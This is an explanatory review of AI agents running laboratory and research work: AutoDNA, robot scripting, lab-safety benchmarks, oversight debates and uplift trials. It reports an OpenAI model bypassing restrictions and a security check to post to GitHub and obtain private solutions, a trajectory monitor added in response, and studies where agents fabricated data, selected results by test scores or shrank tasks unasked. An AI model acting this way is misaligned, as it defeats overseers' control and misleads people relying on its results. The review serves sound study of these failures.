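A planning agent reduced the request to three steps: mix, incubate and measure. A programming agent then wrote the script, using plain-language lists of what each instrument can do. The machine that heats and cools samples, for example, can set a temperature and start a run. The agent wrote only vague pseudocode that no instrument could follow until it was given these lists, which let it produce commands for the robotic arm, pipettes, heater and light sensor. It also had the arm close the tubes before they were heated, which the user had not asked for. At first it left out a transfer of liquid, so the heater and sensor would have worked on empty wells, but it used the instrument descriptions to find and correct the mistake.

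The version of AutoDNA that *Nature* published in November 2026 also runs each script in a simulator, which tracks liquid volumes and checks instrument settings and container positions. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, wrote an accompanying commentary. According to 新浪网's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), a Chinese news report, the commentary describes how the simulator caught a script that tried to measure a sample before its container was in the instrument.

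Once a script is ready, another agent schedules it and sends the commands to the instruments, whose controllers turn them into heat or movement. The sensor readings come back as numbers, and the planning agent decides whether the experiment is finished. In the early demonstration, five of the eight samples tested positive, and the same test done by hand gave the same results.

If the results fall short, the agents write a new plan and a new script. OpenAI ran this kind of loop with GPT-5 and a robotic laboratory belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments on making proteins without living cells, the robots ran them, and GPT-5 used the data to design the next batch. They went through this cycle six times.

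As with debugging, the loop helps only when the agent can tell that something is wrong. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, gradual drift, contamination and sample mix-ups among the persistent problems of biological experiments. If someone swapped two tubes, a simulator would probably still pass the script, because it works from a record of where the tubes should be.

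People also do much of the work that supports the loop. The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) reports that a scientist and an engineer can spend weeks turning one experiment into steps for its robotic system, Big Kahuna. AutoDNA's agents do much of this translation, but people still load materials, repair faults and decide what the results mean.

Interpreting results can be the hardest of these jobs to automate. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a 2023 paper from the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory. The paper reported that the lab had autonomously made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper later needed a correction.

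### Three assemblies on a real robot

ABC-Bench's robot task normally ends in a simulator, but Liu and colleagues also tried it in a laboratory. They used o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model then among the leading models, to write a script to join a piece of DNA to a standard carrier with a commercial kit.

A person acting as the model's assistant gave it the kit's instructions, webcam photographs of the robot's deck and a list of what was in each well. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the script, which the assistant tried to load unchanged. If an error appeared, the assistant sent the model the exact message and asked for a revision. Most errors were wrong names for plates or wrong commands for the robot's gripper, much like Coscientist's mistake with its heating module. The model consistently fixed them on the first attempt.

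All three runs produced the intended DNA, which the researchers confirmed by putting it into bacteria and having the resulting DNA sequenced. This was a higher success rate than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model did not always check its work thoroughly in the simulator available to it. With the real robot, the assistant kept returning errors until none were left.

If they are right, this supports RAND's suggestion that an attentive user could correct many of an agent's mistakes. Copying an error message takes no knowledge of biology, but preparing the robot's deck and growing the bacteria take some laboratory skill, so the experiment doesn't test what a beginner could achieve.

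The better result has other possible explanations. The model could see photographs of the real deck, and the physical robot was a different machine from the one in the simulated task. The scoring also differed, since a simulated script loses marks for each wrong detail, while in the laboratory only the final DNA counted, and a reaction may still work if a volume is slightly off.

Three runs are also very few. A method that works half the time would succeed three times in a row in one case out of eight, and one that works 37 per cent of the time would do so in about 5 per cent of cases. The task was about as favourable as a laboratory task can be, because the DNA piece was a control that the manufacturer supplies with the kit for checking that the procedure works. Every error the model corrected came with a software message, so it never had to work out why a reaction had failed when the script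 had run perfectly.

### What AutoDNA planned and ran

AutoDNA was a much larger project. A central planning agent directs others that search the literature, check which reagents are in stock, suggest reasons for poor results, write code and manage the instruments. In the published study, the system used a commercial kit to test for African swine fever virus and identified a cancer-related mutation in a clinical sample. It could also run several experiments at once, in about a third of the time they would have taken one after another. In an example from the earlier version of the paper, one experiment needed a heater that another was using, so the agents rewrote the script for a different machine that could hold the same temperature.

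The best evidence of planning comes from an experiment on making DNA with enzymes, one letter at a time. The agents had to raise the yield of each addition and then shorten the process. In the earlier version, they raised the yield from 93 to 98 per cent over several rounds by changing the washing solution, adding a detergent and increasing some concentrations. Nobody had given them a list of things to vary. When they tried to save time, the yield slipped and they stopped. 新浪网 gives the published average as 97.8 per cent, similar to what human experts had achieved.

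Small losses compound here, as in the ten-step example. With a success rate of 97.8 per cent per letter, about 84 per cent of eight-letter strands would be complete, but only about 11 per cent of 100-letter strands.

In the longest demonstration, the system stored a digital message in DNA. It made and sequenced 78 strands and recovered the message exactly. 江 (2026) reports in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, for *China Science Daily*, that the full cycle took 11,382 hardware operations and 203.5 hours, or about eight and a half days.

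If those operations were independent and nobody could repeat a failed one, each would need to succeed 99.994 per cent of the time to give the whole run an even chance. That is impressive engineering. But Wu and colleagues counted every call to an instrument as a step, even moving a tube, so the agents did not necessarily make 11,382 decisions. In their earlier run of 9,365 steps, the agents reused a DNA-making procedure retrieved from a previous experiment. The number of steps is better evidence of reliable hardware and scheduling than of the agents' scientific judgement, and we cannot tell from one completed cycle how often such a run would fail.

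Wu and colleagues described the earlier run as free of manual intervention except for restocking reagents. The published study reports more human help. During the storage run, people cleared waste and replaced reagents and other supplies when the system alerted them. Turner (2026) adds in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. AutoDNA is therefore autonomous mainly in its planning and control. The person requesting an experiment may need little expertise, but only because other people have already used theirs to set up the laboratory.

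The system is also hard to copy. Zou warns that every autonomous laboratory could become a custom engineering project unless the industry agrees on a standard way for agents to communicate with instruments. The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not living cells or animals. Turner points out that the paper neither shows that novices could do dangerous work with such a system nor measures how much it would help them.

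### Human oversight and the purpose of an experiment

Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, questioned in *Nature*'s news story on AutoDNA whether the laboratory has enough human oversight. Lucks worries that a person sets up the operation and is then "not in the loop" and unable to keep track of it. Haibo Chen, a co-author of the AutoDNA paper, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorisation and the ability to monitor and pause experiments while they run.

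Lucks and Chen seem to agree that people should keep control, but Chen is describing safeguards the laboratory would need to add. It also matters where the laboratory puts them. AutoDNA carried out about one operation a minute during the storage run. If a person took ten seconds to approve each one, the approvals would take nearly 32 hours in total, and by the second day that person would probably be approving operations without reading them. Authorisation makes more sense at a few points where the experiment's purpose or hazards could change, such as when the agents submit a plan or ask for a new reagent.

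Having people in the building is not enough either, because someone who refills reagents when a machine prompts them to may not know what the experiment is for. *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers*, a proposed framework for managing biosecurity risks in automated laboratories, defines such laboratories partly as places where staff mainly support machine-generated protocols and carry out maintenance, and make few independent decisions about experiments. Staff and their organisations are still accountable for biosafety and biosecurity.

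Zou's commentary separates operational safety, which is about whether an experiment will run properly, from biosecurity, which is partly about whether anyone should run it. Suppose the laundry-enzyme company sends its experiment to an automated laboratory. The simulator checks that the plate is in place, the volumes fit and the heater is set correctly. It would make the same checks on an experiment meant to produce something dangerous, and by catching mistakes it would make that experiment more likely to succeed.

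A better simulator therefore cannot solve the biosecurity problem. Zou calls for screening proposed experiments before they run, which requires some judgement about their purpose and likely products. ChemCrow's automatic stop for controlled chemicals was a simple check of this kind. AutoDNA's agents check stock and discard plans that need reagents the laboratory doesn't have. This might offer some incidental protection, but it depends entirely on what the laboratory stocks.

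AutoDNA's simulator also leaves out many ordinary accidents. An experiment with correct volumes and positions can still cause a fire, toxic fumes or a burn, so a person or another system has to detect those hazards.

### What models know about laboratory safety

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 19 models could recognise such hazards in biology, chemistry and physics laboratories. It has 765 multiple-choice questions, some with images, and 404 written scenarios with 3,128 open-ended questions. None of the questions requires the model to carry out an experiment.

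GPT-4o scored highest on the text-only multiple-choice questions, at 86.55 per cent. In the scenarios, models had to list the hazards or predict what would happen after an unsafe action. DeepSeek-R1 scored 85.85 per cent on predicting consequences, but no model reached 70 per cent on listing hazards. In one scenario, students heated flammable solvents in open containers. GPT-4o described the risk of fire in several ways but missed possible burns from hot containers and the health effects of breathing the vapour.

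GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than GPT-4o, got the top score for listing hazards, 67.85 per cent. Its longer lists gave it an advantage because each extra item was another chance to match the reference answer. When the researchers made every model list the same number of hazards, GPT-4o did better. The original score measures how much of the reference list a model covered, but a model could raise it by adding warnings that a busy researcher would ignore.

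These models are now old, but *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones with images from a robot's cameras in real laboratories. GPT-5.2 scored 76.4 per cent on multiple-choice questions and 53.7 per cent on more open-ended safety tasks, while people scored 92.0 and 87.3 per cent. GPT-5.2 had more trouble seeing hazards than reasoning about them, scoring 69.3 per cent on perception and 91.5 per cent on reasoning within the multiple-choice test. These scores are also out of date, but the gap fits Chan and colleagues' warning that written tests may not predict performance in a laboratory.

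### Can an imperfect check still prevent accidents?

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that LabSafety Bench's results do not show that the models are too unsafe to use. Laboratories rely on several layers of protection, and people miss hazards too, especially when tired or concentrating on something else. A model that misses 30 per cent of hazards can still help if it catches some that a person overlooks.

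The share of hazards that both miss is

share the person misses × share of those that the AI also misses

Radpour gives the example of a person who misses 20 per cent of hazards and an AI that misses 30 per cent. If their errors are independent, the AI will also miss 30 per cent of the hazards that the person missed, so together they miss 6 per cent of all hazards (0.2 × 0.3). A tired person who misses half the hazards would miss only 15 per cent with the same AI's help.

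This result depends mostly on the assumption that the person and the AI miss hazards independently. Some hazards are hard for everyone to spot, so an AI could miss 30 per cent of hazards overall but 60 per cent of those that the person also missed. The pair would then miss 12 per cent. If the AI missed every hazard that the person missed, plus some others, the pair would miss 20 per cent, the same as the person alone.

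Radpour argues that a language model's errors should differ from people's because the model does not get tired or grow careless after months of routine. That is a good reason to expect some benefit from using AI as a second check, but LabSafety Bench suggests the benefit may be smaller for problems caused by improper operation. Models covered an average of about 53 per cent of these problems, compared with about 70 per cent of the most common hazards. If people's lapses often lead to such problems, the AI will be weakest where they most need the check.

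People may also catch fewer hazards themselves when they have an AI to rely on. In Radpour's example, the person catches 80 per cent of hazards when working alone. If the AI's errors were independent of the person's, the person's own rate could fall to a third before the pair did worse than the person had done alone. If the AI missed 60 per cent of what the person missed, a fall to 67 per cent would cancel the benefit. There is some reason to worry about over-reliance. Zhou and colleagues report a survey in which more than 30 per cent of graduate researchers at one university had at least moderate trust in language models' suggestions.

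Conversely, people may ignore the warnings. If the person in the original example acted on only half of the AI's correct warnings about hazards they had missed, the pair would miss 13 per cent of hazards instead of 6. Radpour treats false alarms as a nuisance compared with missed hazards, which is fair for any single warning. But people learn to stop reading warnings when false alarms are frequent, and the long lists that did well on LabSafety Bench could have that effect.

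Radpour acknowledges that correlated errors and complacency are dangerous, and points to a medical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 per cent. If the same proportion of errors, about 55 per cent, remained in the laboratory example, the share of missed hazards would fall from 20 to about 11 per cent. That would be a worthwhile gain, though smaller than if people and models made errors independently. Medical diagnosis may also be a poor guide to laboratory work, and neither LabSafety Bench nor Radpour's paper measured how often people and models miss the same laboratory hazards.

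The reply convincingly defends using AI as an additional check. Zhou and colleagues did not rule out that use, since they recommended choosing models that do well on the benchmark and always keeping them under human oversight. The reply gives much less support to a laboratory where AI replaces the person. In Radpour's main example, removing the person would raise the share of missed hazards from 6 to 30 per cent, which is a good argument for Lucks's position. Adding a second AI to check the first might not bring the share back down to 6 per cent, because two agents built on the same model are likely to overlook many of the same hazards.

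## Failures that appear only over many steps

Checks on each answer or action may find nothing wrong even when the run has gone badly. Suppose the laundry-enzyme company asks an agent whether a new enzyme cleans better than the old one, when the two are equally good. The agent analyses the data in 20 ways, changing which stains it includes or how it averages the readings, and reports only the analysis that most favours the new enzyme. Each analysis may be defensible and its code may run correctly, so only someone who knows about the other 19 can see the problem. If each analysis has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly favouring the new enzyme, and the analyses are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

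Similarly, an agent with permission to read a folder, write a script and send a message may combine these actions to publish something confidential. Short tests can also easily miss rare behaviour. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being something the user would object to, a 20-step test has about a 2 per cent chance of including at least one such step, while a 2,000-step project has an 86 per cent chance.

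### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. During limited, monitored internal use, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

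In one case, the model found a real improvement while working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions and bypassed technical restrictions to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

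This was partly an ordinary mix-up between two sets of instructions, but it is more serious because the restrictions should have resolved the mix-up and didn't. The model got past them after an hour, whereas earlier models had given up. In a test that ended after half an hour, the new model would have seemed as well behaved as the old ones.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. When a security check blocked it, the model bypassed the check and openly told the user what it was doing. Someone reading the whole trajectory could easily have caught this. According to OpenAI, each step can look acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

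OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops and can pause the session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

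The only evidence for these safeguards is OpenAI's own account of a small replay, which does not say how many cases were replayed or what share of the unwanted actions the monitor caught. OpenAI could not recreate the original conditions exactly, so the model did not always attempt the same thing again. The severity ratings may also be too lenient. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, and it did no harm only because it timed out.

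OpenAI reports that doing better on the incident-derived tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. But such tests are better at confirming that a known problem is gone than at finding new ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, warns that a developer who keeps patching issues is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so it also wants limited, monitored use. Such use is sensible when the first failure is an embarrassing post on GitHub, but less reassuring when an agent controls laboratory equipment and the first failure could be an accident.

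### Evidence that goes unused

An agent can also stay within its permissions and still produce unreliable research. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas of science. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify an unknown compound from its spectra. The researchers used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two simple harnesses.

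For a sample of these runs, the researchers labelled each hypothesis, test and piece of evidence in the agent's reasoning and linked the steps that depended on each other. The sample contained 619 tasks according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, but 626 according to the paper's appendix. In 68 per cent of the sample, the agent at least once gathered evidence that it never used. In 53 per cent, it made a claim that it never tested. It revised a hypothesis because the evidence contradicted it in only 26 per cent.

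One agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to identify a compound and suspected a particular ester. It simulated the ester's spectrum and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had only three. The agent wrote that the compound therefore could not be this ester. Two messages later, it submitted the ester as its final answer, arguing that simulations are approximate.

The 68 per cent figure is a poor measure of how badly the agents reasoned, because a run counts if even one piece of evidence goes unused. If an agent overlooks each piece 10 per cent of the time, it will overlook at least one in 41 per cent of runs with five pieces and in 79 per cent of runs with 15. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, left evidence unused in 81 per cent of its runs, compared with 35 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. Claude also revised its hypotheses most often. Agents ignored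 evidence more in procedural tasks, where they did best, than in tasks that depended on hypotheses.

The 26 per cent figure needs similar care because it is a share of all runs, including those in which the first hypothesis was right and needed no revision. In 8 to 24 per cent of runs, depending on the model, the agent met a contradiction and neither revised its hypothesis nor considered an alternative, which is a more informative measure.

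Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the labelling, including for its own runs. Human experts checked a sample of 25 runs and agreed with 95.7 per cent of its labels and links. That is reassuring about the links it drew, but evidence with no link counts as unused, so if Claude missed a link, the agent would appear to have ignored evidence it had used.

A correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), an ICML position paper, reports 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a physics simulation. In eight of them, the agent used incorrect reasoning to reach a result that looked right, and the reasoning failed when the conditions changed. *Plausible but Wrong* (2026), a case study in astrophysics, likewise concludes that the most worrying failures are wrong results presented confidently, with no visible error.

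Ríos-García and colleagues argue that better harnesses will not fix these failures. In their statistical analysis, the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variation in success, and the choice of harness for only 1.5 per cent. But they compared two minimal harnesses that offered the same tools, so the result is compatible with the large effects of more elaborate harnesses such as Biomni.

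The researchers also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to improve results on procedural tasks. On most of the harder tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

None of the three models is among today's best. Science News notes that agents built on reasoning models had not yet been tested, although GPT-OSS-120B produces some reasoning before it answers.

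### Four faults in automated papers

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a machine-learning project from an idea to a finished paper. They looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting only flattering measures, and running many experiments but reporting the one with the best test result. They invented a task that the underlying models could not have seen before, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. Because they controlled the rule and the data, they could test for each fault separately.

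In the test of benchmark choice, the systems had to pick four of 20 datasets, which had random names and appeared in a random order. Each came with a best score to beat, which was higher for easier datasets. The AI Scientist v2 made 47 per cent of its picks from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18 per cent when the researchers left out the scores. Agent Laboratory had no preference for easy datasets. In 82 per cent of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four on the list.

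To detect leaks, Luo and colleagues flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the labels at random, so a method that didn't use leaked test data could not score much above 80 or 70 per cent. Neither system used the test data. But three of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs reported 100 per cent accuracy, after the system had used only part of the data or made up its own. The finished papers did not always disclose this.

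The test for flattering measures gave Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 two equally valid ways to calculate accuracy, with noise that lowered one score more than the other. Neither system consistently chose the measure with the higher score. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which measure the instructions mentioned first, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes replaced both with a measure of its own.

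The clearest fault was in how the systems chose which experiment to report. Luo and colleagues took five finished attempts at each project and ranked them by their results on the training and validation data, which researchers use while developing a method. They then reversed the test scores so that the top-ranked attempt had the worst test result. A system should ignore test scores when making this choice, so reversing them should not change which attempt it picks.

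| | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory chose the best attempt in development | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory chose the worst | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 chose the best attempt in development | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst | 0% | 49% |

Some of the shift away from the best attempt is defensible, because a method that does well in development and badly on the test may be flawed. Choosing the worst attempt in development half the time is much harder to defend. The enzyme company had the same problem, but here the selection is built into the software.

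A reader of the finished paper would probably not notice these faults. Luo and colleagues asked an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for each fault in 200 projects, half of which contained it. The auditor was right 51.4 per cent of the time when it had only the paper, which is close to chance, and 74 per cent of the time when it also had the logs and code. Accuracy rose most for data leaks, from 45.5 to 80 per cent.

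That is a big improvement, but not enough to rely on. With the logs and code, the auditor caught 78 per cent of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the sound ones. If one project in ten were flawed, it would flag about 78 flawed projects and 270 sound ones in every 1,000, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. The researchers planted some of the faults by hand, and these may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. A newer model might well be a better auditor.

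### Do newer models do better?

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) came closest to repeating these tests on newer models. It tested seven models, including GPT 5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reused the coloured-shapes task in two of its 33 scenarios. No model peeked at test data or reported only favourable measures, and only one of 21 runs testing benchmark choice was a clear failure.

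Better models may explain this, but so may the different harness. The worst fault Luo and colleagues found was that the component that compares finished experiments could see the test scores. Yang and colleagues used a simple agent without such a component, so their results cannot show whether that fault persists.

The tests did reveal other problems. Each scenario tempts the agent to do something improper, and many cannot be completed honestly, for example because a data file has column headings but no data. In those cases, the agent should stop and explain the problem. Of 231 runs, 34 per cent had flawed methods or worse, including 16 per cent that involved clear misconduct. All seven models made up data at least once when the real data were missing. In one run, Claude reported loading 2,400 rows from an empty file, then wrote a maintenance schedule for four machines that were not in the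 file.

The agents had instructions not to stop or report failure. When Yang and colleagues removed this pressure from the missing-data scenarios, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6 to 3.2 per cent of runs. The agents made up data about as often as before but usually disclosed it.

Yang and colleagues asked Kimi 2.5 Pro to turn an incomplete laboratory notebook into a standard procedure. The model filled the gaps with invented settings and attributed them to the scientific literature. This kind of failure could cause a laboratory accident, because someone following the procedure would have no reason to doubt the settings.

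The scenarios were designed as traps, so the 34 per cent of runs with problems is not an estimate for ordinary research. Each type of misconduct had only three scenarios, and the researchers graded the runs themselves without measuring how well the graders agreed.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested more recent models on real open problems. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own computational papers and set conditions that a good follow-up should meet. Nine agents each tackled 15 problems, producing 135 papers. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because the paper did not match the code or its numbers contradicted the agent's records. GPT-6-Astra passed the integrity check on 11 problems, GPT-5.6-Sol on six, Claude Opus 5.5 on four, and the other six agents on none.

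A paper fails the check if it breaks even one integrity condition. Claude Opus 4.8 never passed, but it met 65 per cent of the conditions. GPT-6-Astra met 98 per cent, which is clear progress, though its papers still fell short of what the scientists wanted.

Lee and colleagues read 64 of the trajectories to find out what went wrong. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of its schedule. It then wrote a program to check that everything was finished, and based the program on the schedule instead of the plan. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews. The four experiments never ran, even though each step made sense given the one before.

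In 34 trajectories, the agent noticed a shortfall but reported it or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. In 21, it made the task smaller without permission. Reporting a shortfall is at least honest, but these agents had no time limit, unlike a researcher who might do the same to meet a deadline.

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had reported similar behaviour in a small case study of four machine-learning projects, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude models. Three projects failed. In one, the training run hit a time limit with 1 per cent of its steps complete, and the coding agent replaced the planned method with a simpler one, abandoning the idea the project was meant to test. The agents also fell back on outdated software, lost track of earlier decisions, declared success too early, and showed weak subject knowledge and poor judgement about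 experiments.

The fourth project produced a paper that passed human and AI review at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. People still had to tone down the paper's claims. Four projects are too few to show how common any of these problems are, but the switch to an easier task appears in both studies.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numbers from 18 of the *Into the Unknown* papers by hand and found 53 without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files but for a different experiment, measure or run, so they were misattributed rather than invented. One paper, for example, reported a standard deviation from another run as a method's error. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are misattributed in this way.

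The researchers conclude that agents mostly attach real numbers to the wrong results. Their examples are persuasive, but the count is weaker evidence than it looks because the files contain so many numbers. When they searched for values they knew were wrong, 88 per cent of those also turned up somewhere in the files. One paper reported that a method multiplied the number of operations by 1.57, and the only match was a step that had taken 1.57 seconds, which could easily be a coincidence. Either way, an automated check that only looks for a number somewhere in the files would miss most of these errors.

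Lee and colleagues used GPT-6-Astra to grade the papers, and GPT-6-Astra came first. To check for favouritism, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of them. Claude also ranked OpenAI's agents ahead of Anthropic's and the open-weight models, so favouritism is unlikely to explain OpenAI's lead. But it passed 12 of the 30 papers on integrity, whereas GPT-6-Astra had passed six. The figure of 114 failures is therefore much less reliable than the ranking, since a different judge might have passed many more papers.

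## What trials with human users show

The person using an AI system may catch its mistakes or act on them, and may not know what to ask it. Tests of the system alone leave out these effects. Uplift trials include them by comparing people who have AI with similar people who don't.

### How an uplift trial works

To test whether an AI assistant helps beginners make an enzyme, the laundry-enzyme company could recruit 100 people with no laboratory experience and randomly assign them to two groups of 50. Both groups would get the same laboratory, task, deadline and access to the web, but only one would get the AI. If 30 people succeeded with the AI and 20 without it, the success rates would be 60% and 40%, an uplift of 20 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5.

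Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more able or more motivated than those who don't. The control group shows how many people would have succeeded with ordinary resources. Whoever judges the results should not know who had the AI. A trial about misuse also needs a harmless substitute task that requires similar skills to the dangerous one, and an unrealistic substitute makes the results less relevant.

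In a trial, participants have to work out what to ask the AI, spot bad advice and carry out good advice. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews with 16 practitioners about their trials, points out that benchmarks often neglect this interaction. Red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful help from a model, involves people but often lacks the controls needed to tell how much difference the AI made.

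AI is also hard to study in this way because developers may change a model halfway through a trial, and people in the control group may get AI answers from an ordinary search engine. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse how well participants use AI now with how well they would use it after a few years of practice. Decisions about safety often depend on that future skill, which a trial doesn't measure.

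### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI's effect on novices in a biology laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the web, but with AI tools blocked.

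The tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but involved nothing that causes disease. Participants got goals instead of instructions and could try as often as they liked. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it.

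The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was significant either. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, with a P value of 0.025. The P value is the probability of seeing at least this large an advantage if the AI made no difference. This one is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Hong and colleagues tested four tasks without adjusting for the greater chance of a false positive. A strict adjustment would have required a P value below 0.0125.

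This task also shows why a control group matters. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, although the researchers had expected beginners to find it hard without a teacher. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited the AI with all 53 successes in the group that used it.

The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the non-profit that ran the trial, describes a positive trend. The count of 21 is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so a few strong participants could raise the completion rate at every step. After seeing the main results, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated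 that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

### What the null result can rule out

*AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) states that AI "does not yet significantly help novices perform hands-on laboratory tasks". That is accurate as a statistical statement, but readers could easily mistake "no significant difference" for "no difference". The confidence interval is consistent with AI having cut the success rate by three-quarters or having more than doubled it.

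The interval is so wide because few people in either group succeeded. A trial's power is its chance of finding a significant difference when there is a real difference of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for 90 per cent power, assuming that 18.8 per cent would succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Only 6.6 per cent succeeded without AI. At that rate, they calculate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12 per cent, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. By the standard formula, detecting a doubling with 90 per cent power would take about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as took part.

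The trial does rule out very large gains for these participants and models. Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, giving a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 13 per cent for the group's success rate. That is far below the 40 per cent the researchers had planned for, and below what most forecasters expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters for predictions before the results were known. The median prediction was 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent, overestimating both the beginners' own ability and the help AI would give them. People with a record of accurate forecasting came closest, at 8 and 16 per cent.

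Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and models without safety classifiers, any of which a real attacker might struggle to get. But they could not study the tasks outside the sessions, as an attacker could, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped the models diagnose problems. A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), suggests that many people may be slow to learn how to use AI well, so trials could underestimate how much it can help them. That is plausible, but participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

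### Novices at a computer

AI made a much bigger difference to work done on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program in Python, typically did one long coding or design task each, with or without AI. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Everyone could search the web, and those with AI could consult several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Claude Opus 4.

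Average accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and just over 17 per cent with it, about three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

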